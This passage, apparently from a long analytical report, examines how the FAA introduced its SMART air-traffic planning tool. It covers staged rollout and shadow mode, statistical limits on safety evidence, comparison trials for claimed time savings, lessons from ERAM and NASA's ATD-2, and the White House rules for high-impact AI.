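|---|---|---|
| One shift a month without the planner | 600 extra shifts a year for the colleagues who stand by, or about three full-time staff | Managers produce as many correct plans per hour as they did before the planner arrived |
| Two simulator days a year | 100 working days, plus instructors and equipment | Staff notice and handle a failure they haven't rehearsed |
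| Planning first and comparing afterward | Five minutes per recommendation, which is 20 minutes a day for four recommendations but 167 hours a day for 2,000 | Managers' own plans hold up better against the actual weather and traffic |
| Minimum recent practice | Record-keeping, and gaps in the roster when someone's practice lapses | Staff who barely meet the minimum do as well in drills as those who exceed it |

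Planning first is the best value as long as SMART makes only a few recommendations a day. Simulator days come next because they are the only safe way to rehearse a failure in bad weather. Monthly shifts without the planner cost the most, and a service could begin with half a shift.

### Measuring skill and spotting a decline

The service should test its managers before they start using the planner, because it can't measure that baseline later. Comparing scores before and after would have the same problem as the Polish study, since workload and staffing may change between the tests. The service could instead randomly assign managers to practice every month or every three months, then test both groups on the same simulated storm after a year. A difference between the groups would be good evidence about how much practice people need.

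Accuracy alone may reveal a decline late. In Volz's last session, the clearest differences between the groups were in time and effort. A manager who gets the right answer but takes half as long again may fall behind on a busy afternoon. Other early signs are that she:

- loses her place in a plan, for example by moving a flight twice;
- says that something looks wrong but doesn't check it against another source;
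- can no longer give a rough traffic estimate before looking at the screen;
- passes every manual task to the same experienced colleague;
- asks to turn the planner back on before a practice session ends.

Okumura and colleagues tracked their doctors with a running total, which can reveal a slow decline sooner than comparing yearly averages. Suppose a manager normally gets 80 percent of her manual plans right. Each correct plan adds 0.2 to her total and each wrong one subtracts 0.8, so the total stays level on average while her skill is unchanged. If she drops to 60 percent, the average change per plan is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.8 = −0.2, and after 20 plans the total will have fallen by about 4. Bad luck could also cause a fall like this, so the supervisor should respond with another drill, not a penalty.

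The score also has to cover the plans that matter most. A letter about Okumura's study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out that doctors had found large growths and cancers more often without the AI, even though the overall detection rate looked good. The letter's explanation is that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. A traffic manager's average score could similarly stay high because she handles easy days well, so the service should score stormy days separately.

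### When practice costs more than it saves

An obvious objection is that all this practice is a waste of money once the planner rarely fails. In purely financial terms, practice is worthwhile if:

yearly cost of practice < failures per year × loss that practice prevents in each failure

Suppose practice costs $600,000 a year and prevents $400,000 of delays and cancellations in each failure. It is worth the money if there are two failures a year, because it saves $800,000, but not if there is only one. This is compatible with Bainbridge's conclusion, because people may need more practice as failures become rarer even though the practice becomes less worth its cost.

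But the calculation leaves out failures in which the planner keeps running but produces bad plans. A manager who can still estimate traffic by hand is more likely to notice a bad plan on an ordinary day. If catching bad plans saves $20,000 a month, that adds $240,000 a year, and practice pays for itself even with one failure a year. Delay costs also don't measure safety, which may justify practice that loses money.

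The objection is strongest when the operation has a safe, cheap fallback that requires little planning. Bainbridge thought that if a process is simple and cheap to shut down, the straightforward solution is to do so automatically. A warehouse that can stop shipping for an afternoon doesn't need people who can rebuild its delivery schedule by hand. NATS also had a good case when it decided against 200 extra staff to type in flight plans, because it could limit traffic instead.

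For air traffic, the objection justifies reducing practice but not ending it. If the fallback is a set of pre-agreed routes and rates, managers only need to be able to choose the right routes, set a rate that suits the controllers on duty, and sort out the flights that SMART has already moved, rather than match SMART's plans by hand. They can rehearse this in a day or two a year, and in return the FAA would accept longer delays during a failure. A grid operator can't cut practice as much, because someone has to decide which power plants to run whether or not the software works.

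The argument for cutting practice also depends on a good estimate of how often the planner fails, which takes years to obtain. A planner that fails 12 times a year on average has about a 5 percent chance of running for its first three months without a failure.

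## Putting the planner into use in stages

A planner may run well for its first few months by luck, so a good start isn't enough reason to rely on it. An organization can learn more, at less risk, by introducing the planner in stages, starting with tests that can't affect real flights and giving it more influence only when the results justify it.

Managers should write down the conditions for moving to each stage before they see any results. If they wait, someone with a launch date to meet can find an encouraging number in almost any trial. Managers also need to decide in advance which results would move the planner back a stage, because withdrawing a system after announcing it is embarrassing.

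### Four stages and the tests between them

In the first stage, called *replay*, engineers feed the planner data from past days, hour by hour, and compare its forecasts with what happened. They should include plenty of stormy days and use only days that the vendor didn't use to build the planner, since software can do very well on examples it has already processed. The planner must also receive only the data that was available at the time. If the data for noon includes a corrected weather report from 6 p.m., the noon forecast will look more accurate than it would have been in real use.

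Past traffic is an imperfect test of the planner's forecasts, because the managers on duty may have held flights to prevent the overload that the planner forecasts. Engineers can partly correct for this by restoring the held flights to the times the airlines first filed.

In *shadow mode*, the planner runs on live data, but its advice goes only to people who can't act on it. This can reveal late data feeds, software that slows down on busy days, and advice that keeps changing. An air traffic service can run shadow mode across the whole country at once, because a bad recommendation can't affect any flights. But the service won't learn how a busy manager responds to the advice, or how following it affects traffic.

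Managers first act on the advice in a limited area. The service should pick one with moderate traffic and spare controllers, where a mistake is easier to handle. It can also cap reroutes per hour, put an extra manager on each shift, and keep the traffic limits it used before adopting the planner.

The service then adds other areas in groups. Plans that each look sensible locally may together overfill a sector in Ohio, a problem that a trial in one area can't reveal.

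The table suggests tests for each stage. A service would have to adjust the numbers to its own traffic.

| Stage | Evidence that allows the next step | Result that sends the planner back | Fallback drill to pass first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | On 50 stormy days, its traffic forecasts are more accurate than those of the older system | It does well only on calm days, or gives confident advice from a frozen roster. The vendor has to fix it and use new test days | Managers plan some of the same days in a simulator without it, which measures fallback capacity |
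| Shadow mode | Its forecasts are as accurate on 20 live stormy days as they were in replay | Accuracy drops on live data. It returns to replay | Engineers freeze a data feed without warning, and staff notice and switch to the older tools within the time margin |
| Limited area | Managers reject at least 80% of bad plans that instructors plant in a simulator, and sectors overload no more often than in similar areas without the planner | An accepted plan overloads a sector, and reviewers find that the planner's forecast was at fault. It returns to shadow mode | The planner stops at 3 p.m. in a simulated storm, with six flights already on new routes |
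| Wider advice | Each new group of areas passes the same tests, and forecasts stay accurate when many plans interact | Several accepted plans together overload a sector. Advice shrinks to the previous area | The Command Center, facilities and airlines work for several hours without the planner, and for part of that time without telephone conferences |

The drills come before each step because a service becomes more dependent on the planner as more areas use it. If the planner stops during the first stage, a manager can ask colleagues in other areas for help, but after a national expansion those colleagues will have lost it too.

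The software can also change between stages. If the vendor retrains the forecasting model in October, the results from September are for the old version. The new version should go through replay and a short period in shadow mode while managers keep using the old one. A change to the screen layout wouldn't need this, though it might need a test with users.

Someone who isn't responsible for the launch date should decide whether the planner has passed. If the evidence is unclear, for instance because only three storms occurred in two months, that person should extend the stage.

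### How the FAA introduced SMART

In May 2026, SMART was at about the replay stage. CAPA's *US FAA Administrator* (2026) reports that Thales, Palantir and Air Space Intelligence had each built a simulation of the national airspace for the FAA. On June 22, the agency announced that it had awarded Air Space Intelligence a 12-year, $875 million contract, according to Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026). The launch followed 13 weeks later.

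The FAA originally planned something close to the third and fourth stages above. According to Broderick, in *FAA Expands On New ATC Software Deployment Details*, it would start with high-altitude en route airspace and expand as it validated the process. Airlines thought September was too soon even for that. Steve Fulton, a senior FAA adviser, said it was unusual for the industry to tell the agency "You're going too fast", but that he was hearing it from the operators working on SMART. Jalopnik's *FAA Announces AI Models To Fix Its Safety And Congestion Issues* took the remark from Aviation Week.

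Three days before the launch, Politico reported that airlines still couldn't get answers to basic questions, including whether they could opt out (Raw Story, *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed*, 2026). Some of the confusion had eased by then. The FAA had settled on a more modest rollout and explained its plans to the airlines in the preceding week, according to an excerpt from the same Politico article (LampLighter, *Inside Airlines' Panic as FAA Pushed New AI Tool*, 2026).

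On September 21, the FAA began limited operations with flights at Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised to "slow roll this," according to FedScoop, and told travelers to look for improvement by the following summer, not by Christmas. The agency planned a 90-day evaluation, which would have ended on December 20.

The FAA expanded SMART to all 22 en route centers on November 10, after 50 days. It doesn't appear to have announced any centers in between. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution called Atlanta one of the first places to see the tool, so the area may have been an informal intermediate step, or it may have just handled flights on their way to Washington.

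On December 1, after the expansion, Bedford told a House subcommittee that the FAA was still validating SMART with airlines. According to MeriTalk, he said the agency had started with SMART because airlines could try it sooner than the larger project it belongs to, Flow Management Data and Services, which is still in development.

### The dispute over the expansion

The FAA first defends SMART on the grounds that specialists in Washington, the Command Center and local managers all review a recommendation before it takes effect. Bedford told the subcommittee that the agency had put a safety officer on the project and had expanded it because aviation stakeholders asked to test it on routes outside the capital region. *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026) reports that the FAA also credits SMART with helping to reroute 180 flights by November 10, saving an average of 10 minutes and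 nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight.

House Democrats object mainly to the order of events. In an October 9 letter from the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, lawmakers asked whether the FAA had made a formal "In-Service Decision", its approval for a new system to enter operation. They requested the signed safety risk document and asked whether the agency had skipped or shortened any reviews to meet the launch date, and which metrics it would use to judge whether the 90 days had been a success. The FAA's announcement of the expansion a month later did not address their questions about testing and training, Ryan reports.

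Twenty-four House Democrats wrote again on November 24. They pointed out that the FAA had expanded SMART 50 days into the 90-day period, and asked for the performance data that justified the expansion. They also asked how air traffic control would keep running if SMART had an outage, and set a deadline of November 30, according to AVweb. At the hearing on December 1, Bedford still named no benchmarks.

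Another group of 23 Democrats had already asked the Government Accountability Office, in a letter dated October 13, to examine how the FAA assesses SMART's risks, how it plans to test and certify the system, and whether it has measurable standards for safety and reliability. They also asked why the FAA had started in airspace as congested as Washington's instead of somewhere simpler, MeriTalk reports. The letter set no deadline, so an audit may come too late to influence the rollout.

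Washington is hard to defend as the site of a first safety test. The region has three major airports close together, and a collision there in January 2025 killed 67 people. It is convenient because the SMART specialists work in the city and the Command Center is in nearby Virginia. A difficult area is also a good test of whether a planner can cope with congestion, but shadow mode could have shown this first.

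The controllers' union supports planning ahead but has not vouched for SMART. In April, its president, Nick Daniels, said that a tool for managing the airspace in advance of each day's traffic had been missing, according to AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*. When SMART launched in September, the union said it had played no part in the design, testing or implementation, and so couldn't comment on how the system would affect controllers, WWNO reports.

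Airline executives praised SMART in public while their staff worried about the schedule. Scott Kirby of United Airlines told The Washington Post that it could do more to cut delays than anything in decades, but only "if it works as we think it can", according to Common Dreams. FedScoop reports that a conversation with Bedford eased some of the concerns of Representative Don Beyer, a critic of the FAA, but he later signed the October letter and called for independently verified testing.

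The stakeholders' requests are evidence that airlines saw potential in SMART, but not that it was ready. An airline that wants to try a route from Chicago to Dallas doesn't need all 22 centers to join at once. The FAA has a technical argument for wide coverage, because a flight across the country passes through several centers, and a planner that can advise only one of them will miss many of the best routes.

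Shadow mode would have met much of that need. The FAA could have let SMART produce forecasts and routes for all 22 centers while managers acted on them only around Washington. Airlines could have compared the suggested routes with the ones they flew, and the agency would have collected far more results than it got from 180 reroutes.

Expanding SMART carries modest risk while it reroutes only a few flights a day and the older system remains available. The more serious problem is that nobody outside the FAA can tell what result would make the agency slow down. The agency may have set conditions internally. If so, publishing them would take little effort and would answer much of the criticism.

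### What 180 reroutes can show about safety

If none of the 180 reroutes overloaded a sector or caused any other serious problem, that would be encouraging, but a planner with a fairly high rate of serious problems could also get through 180 cases without one.

If each reroute has a probability p of causing a serious problem, and the reroutes are independent of one another, the chance of n reroutes without a problem is:

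(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true failure rate were 1 in 100, the chance of getting through 180 reroutes without a failure would be 0.99¹⁸⁰, or about 16 percent, so the FAA could easily have done it by luck.

Statisticians usually report the 95 percent upper bound, which is the highest rate that would still leave a 5 percent chance of such a clean record. They find it by setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for p. For large n, the answer is close to 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. For 180 reroutes, the bound is 3/180, or about 1.7 percent.

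Whether 1.7 percent is acceptable depends on how many flights the planner will reroute. At fewer than four reroutes a day, that rate would mean a serious problem about every 17 days. If SMART rerouted 1 percent of the 50,000 flights that the FAA coordinates on a busy day, there would be about eight serious problems a day. The true rate may be much lower than the bound, but 180 reroutes are too few to show that.

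The rule of three also gives the number of trouble-free cases needed to show that the rate is below some target.

| Target rate | Trouble-free reroutes needed | Time at 180 every 50 days | Time at 500 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 83 days | Less than a day |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2.3 years | 6 days |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 23 years | 60 days |

If one serious problem occurs, the FAA would need about 47,000 cases instead of 30,000 to show that the rate of such problems is below 1 in 10,000.

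The table supports expanding, because the FAA can't collect 30,000 reroutes from three airports in any reasonable time. But the last column shows the danger of expanding quickly. At 500 reroutes a day, a planner with a problem rate of 1 in 100 would cause about five serious problems on the first day. The agency could gather evidence without taking that risk by increasing the daily number gradually, perhaps doubling it each time the planner passes its tests.

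These calculations are optimistic because reroutes aren't independent. If SMART misjudges a line of storms, it may give bad advice for 20 flights in one afternoon and no more bad advice that month. The FAA may therefore learn more from counting days than reroutes. After 50 days without trouble, the upper bound is about 6 percent of days. If only 10 of those days were stormy, the bound for stormy days is 26 percent, so a planner that caused trouble on one stormy day in four could have produced the same record.

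Replay and shadow mode help here because they can produce thousands of recommendations without risk. Experienced managers can review a sample and mark the ones that would have been unsafe. Their judgment is weaker evidence than a real outcome, but 3,000 reviewed plans from 50 different storms would be more informative about the planner than 180 reroutes from one autumn.

An operation also has to define "serious problem" beforehand. Collisions between airliners are so rare, with or without a planner, that counting them over 30,000 cases would reveal little. Overloaded sectors are common enough to measure and are the harm that a bad plan is most likely to cause. Without a written definition, staff may describe the first overload as normal heavy traffic.

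### Why time saved needs a comparison group

Verifying an average saving of 10 minutes requires an estimate of how long those flights would have taken on their original routes, which nobody flew. If the FAA compared the actual flight times with SMART's estimates for the original routes, any overestimate would be counted as time saved.

Managers might also have rerouted some of the flights without SMART. Suppose a flight's original route would have taken 120 minutes, the SMART route took 110, and a manager using the older system would have found one that took 113. The SMART route saved 10 minutes compared with leaving the flight on its original route, but the FAA is paying for the three minutes saved compared with normal practice.

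The rerouted flights may also have delayed others. If the six flights in the Reagan National example each save 10 minutes, but their arrival in the western sector delays eight other flights by five minutes each, the net saving is 60 − 40 = 20 minutes. The average saving for the rerouted flights alone would still be 10 minutes.

To avoid these problems, the FAA could randomly choose the days when managers receive SMART's advice, and have them use the older tools on other days. It would then compare delays for all flights in the area, including those SMART gave no advice on. This wouldn't put passengers at extra risk, because on days without advice managers would work as they did before September 2026.

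A simpler trial could assign individual recommendations at random, forwarding half and withholding the rest. A common rule of thumb for the number of flights needed in each group is:

n = 16 × (s/d)²

Here d is the difference the FAA hopes to detect and s is the standard deviation, or how much delays vary from one flight to the next. With a difference of 10 minutes and a standard deviation of 30, each group needs 16 × 9 = 144 flights. That gives the trial about an 80 percent chance of detecting a real saving of 10 minutes. The trial would need more flights if those on the same day tend to run late together, and it would miss some of the delays passed on to other flights.

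The FAA could have tested its claim about time within a few months, though testing safety at the same pace would take many years. The nationwide expansion has made the test harder because no centers without SMART remain for comparison. If the agency had added the 22 centers in several groups, in random order, the groups still waiting would have served as a comparison for those that had started.

The total savings so far are also small, at 1,800 minutes (180 × 10), or 30 hours, and about 14,400 gallons of fuel. According to CAPA, Bedford said in May that adjusting the airlines' whole schedule in advance could save about a billion dollars a month in crew costs, fuel and maintenance. The early results neither support nor contradict that estimate, because rerouting a few flights on the day is a different task. To test it, the FAA would need a separate trial of schedule changes with its own comparison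 group.

### ERAM and the return to the old computer

The FAA previously had difficulty introducing ERAM (En Route Automation Modernization), the en route controllers' tracking system, which replaced an older system called Host at 20 centers. The FAA began at Salt Lake City in 2009, with Seattle as the other early site, and planned to finish by the end of 2010. Both centers are less busy than those around New York or Chicago.

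ERAM had passed laboratory tests, but serious faults appeared once controllers used it with live traffic. It sometimes displayed one aircraft's flight data next to another aircraft, and it had trouble transferring flights between controllers. The two centers went back to Host while engineers worked on the faults. The last center completed the change in March 2015, more than four years late, and the delay added over $300 million to the cost.

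The early centers could return to Host because the FAA had kept it ready. This made the failures expensive but manageable. SMART's users have the same protection as long as the FAA keeps its older planning system.

Government auditors attributed the delays partly to the FAA involving controllers too late. The agency later had union controllers help find and rank faults. Excluding the union from SMART's design and testing repeats the mistake, although traffic managers may have taken part without the union.

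ERAM's faults were easy to notice. If the wrong flight number appears beside an aircraft, the controller will often see it within minutes and can ask to go back to the old system. A poor SMART plan might only show up hours later as a busy sector, and the controller there may blame the weather. A planner therefore needs written conditions for returning to the old system even more than ERAM did, because its users are less likely to ask for the change.

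A fault in ERAM was far more dangerous than one in SMART, because controllers can't separate aircraft without a system like ERAM. This could justify a faster rollout for SMART, but not skipping the tests between stages.

### NASA's three-phase trial

A more encouraging example is ATD-2 (Airspace Technology Demonstration 2), which NASA ran with the FAA, airlines and the controllers' union from 2017 to 2021. Its software predicted when each aircraft could take off and advised holding some at the gate with their engines off, to avoid burning fuel in line for the runway. Like SMART, it gave advice about traffic before departure and left separation to controllers.

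The first phase began at Charlotte Douglas airport in September 2017. Staff initially used gate holds during only one of the airport's daily rush periods, so that a bad schedule could disrupt only part of the day, and added other periods later. In the second phase, the team improved the scheduling at Charlotte with more data before taking it anywhere else.

The third phase moved to the Dallas area, where two large airports share the surrounding airspace. The software there also suggested alternative departure routes when weather or traffic blocked the usual ones, which is very close to what SMART does. Each phase added something untested, either a new function or a more complicated location, after the earlier parts had been in daily use for a year or more.

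The pandemic cut air traffic sharply during the Dallas phase, so the software faced less congestion than NASA had planned for. A trial could run its full two years and still not include enough busy, stormy days, which is why the table of stages above counts stormy days instead of weeks.

Unlike the FAA, NASA was running a research project and had not promised to cut travelers' delays by the next summer. Its pace of four years for two metropolitan areas would be very slow for a national system, but the FAA could have followed the same order more quickly. It could have begun with SMART's weather forecasts, added suggested routes a month later, and left advice on airlines' schedules until it had evidence about the forecasts and routes.

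### What the White House requires of high-impact AI

The FAA may already have a duty to do some of this. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies that use AI. The strictest rules apply to *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit", which the lawmakers quoted in their October letter.

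For high-impact AI, an agency must:

- test the system before deployment, under conditions like those in which people will use it;
- write an assessment of its likely effects, and have someone independent of the project review it;
- monitor the system after deployment for changes in performance and harmful results;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide human oversight and a suitable fail-safe, so that a failure is less likely to cause serious harm;
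- ask users and the public for feedback, and offer a way to appeal where a decision affects an individual.

Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to put these practices in place. That deadline was five months before SMART's launch. An agency that has not done so is supposed to stop using the system until it does. Its chief AI officer can waive a requirement, but has to give the reasons in writing.

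The lawmakers asked whether the Department of Transportation had classified SMART as high-impact. They also requested either the records of these practices or the written determination that the practices weren't necessary. The department doesn't appear to have published an answer, so SMART's classification is unknown.

The definition of high-impact AI depends on how much a decision relies on the AI's output, not on who gives the final approval. The department could still argue that SMART isn't high-impact because it controls nothing and people make every decision. *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026) reports that one participant said early in the project that it wasn't focused on "safety critical functions". But if managers accept most of SMART's routes without working out their own, its output is a principal basis for their decisions. Those decisions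 affect safety because they determine how many aircraft a controller has to handle.

The memorandum also exempts pilot projects of limited size and duration if the chief AI officer certifies and tracks them. The exemption might have covered the launch at three airports, but it would be much harder to apply to a system that advises all 22 en route centers. The expansion on November 10 therefore made the question of SMART's status more pressing.

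Classing SMART as high-impact would be the safer reading, and it would require little beyond the tests before deployment, independent review and training that a careful rollout should include anyway. But the memorandum sets no pass mark, such as a maximum rate of overloaded sectors, and doesn't require an agency to prove that its staff can work without the system. Even if the FAA complied in full, it would still have to decide what SMART must achieve, and which fallback drills its managers must pass, before the system gives more advice.
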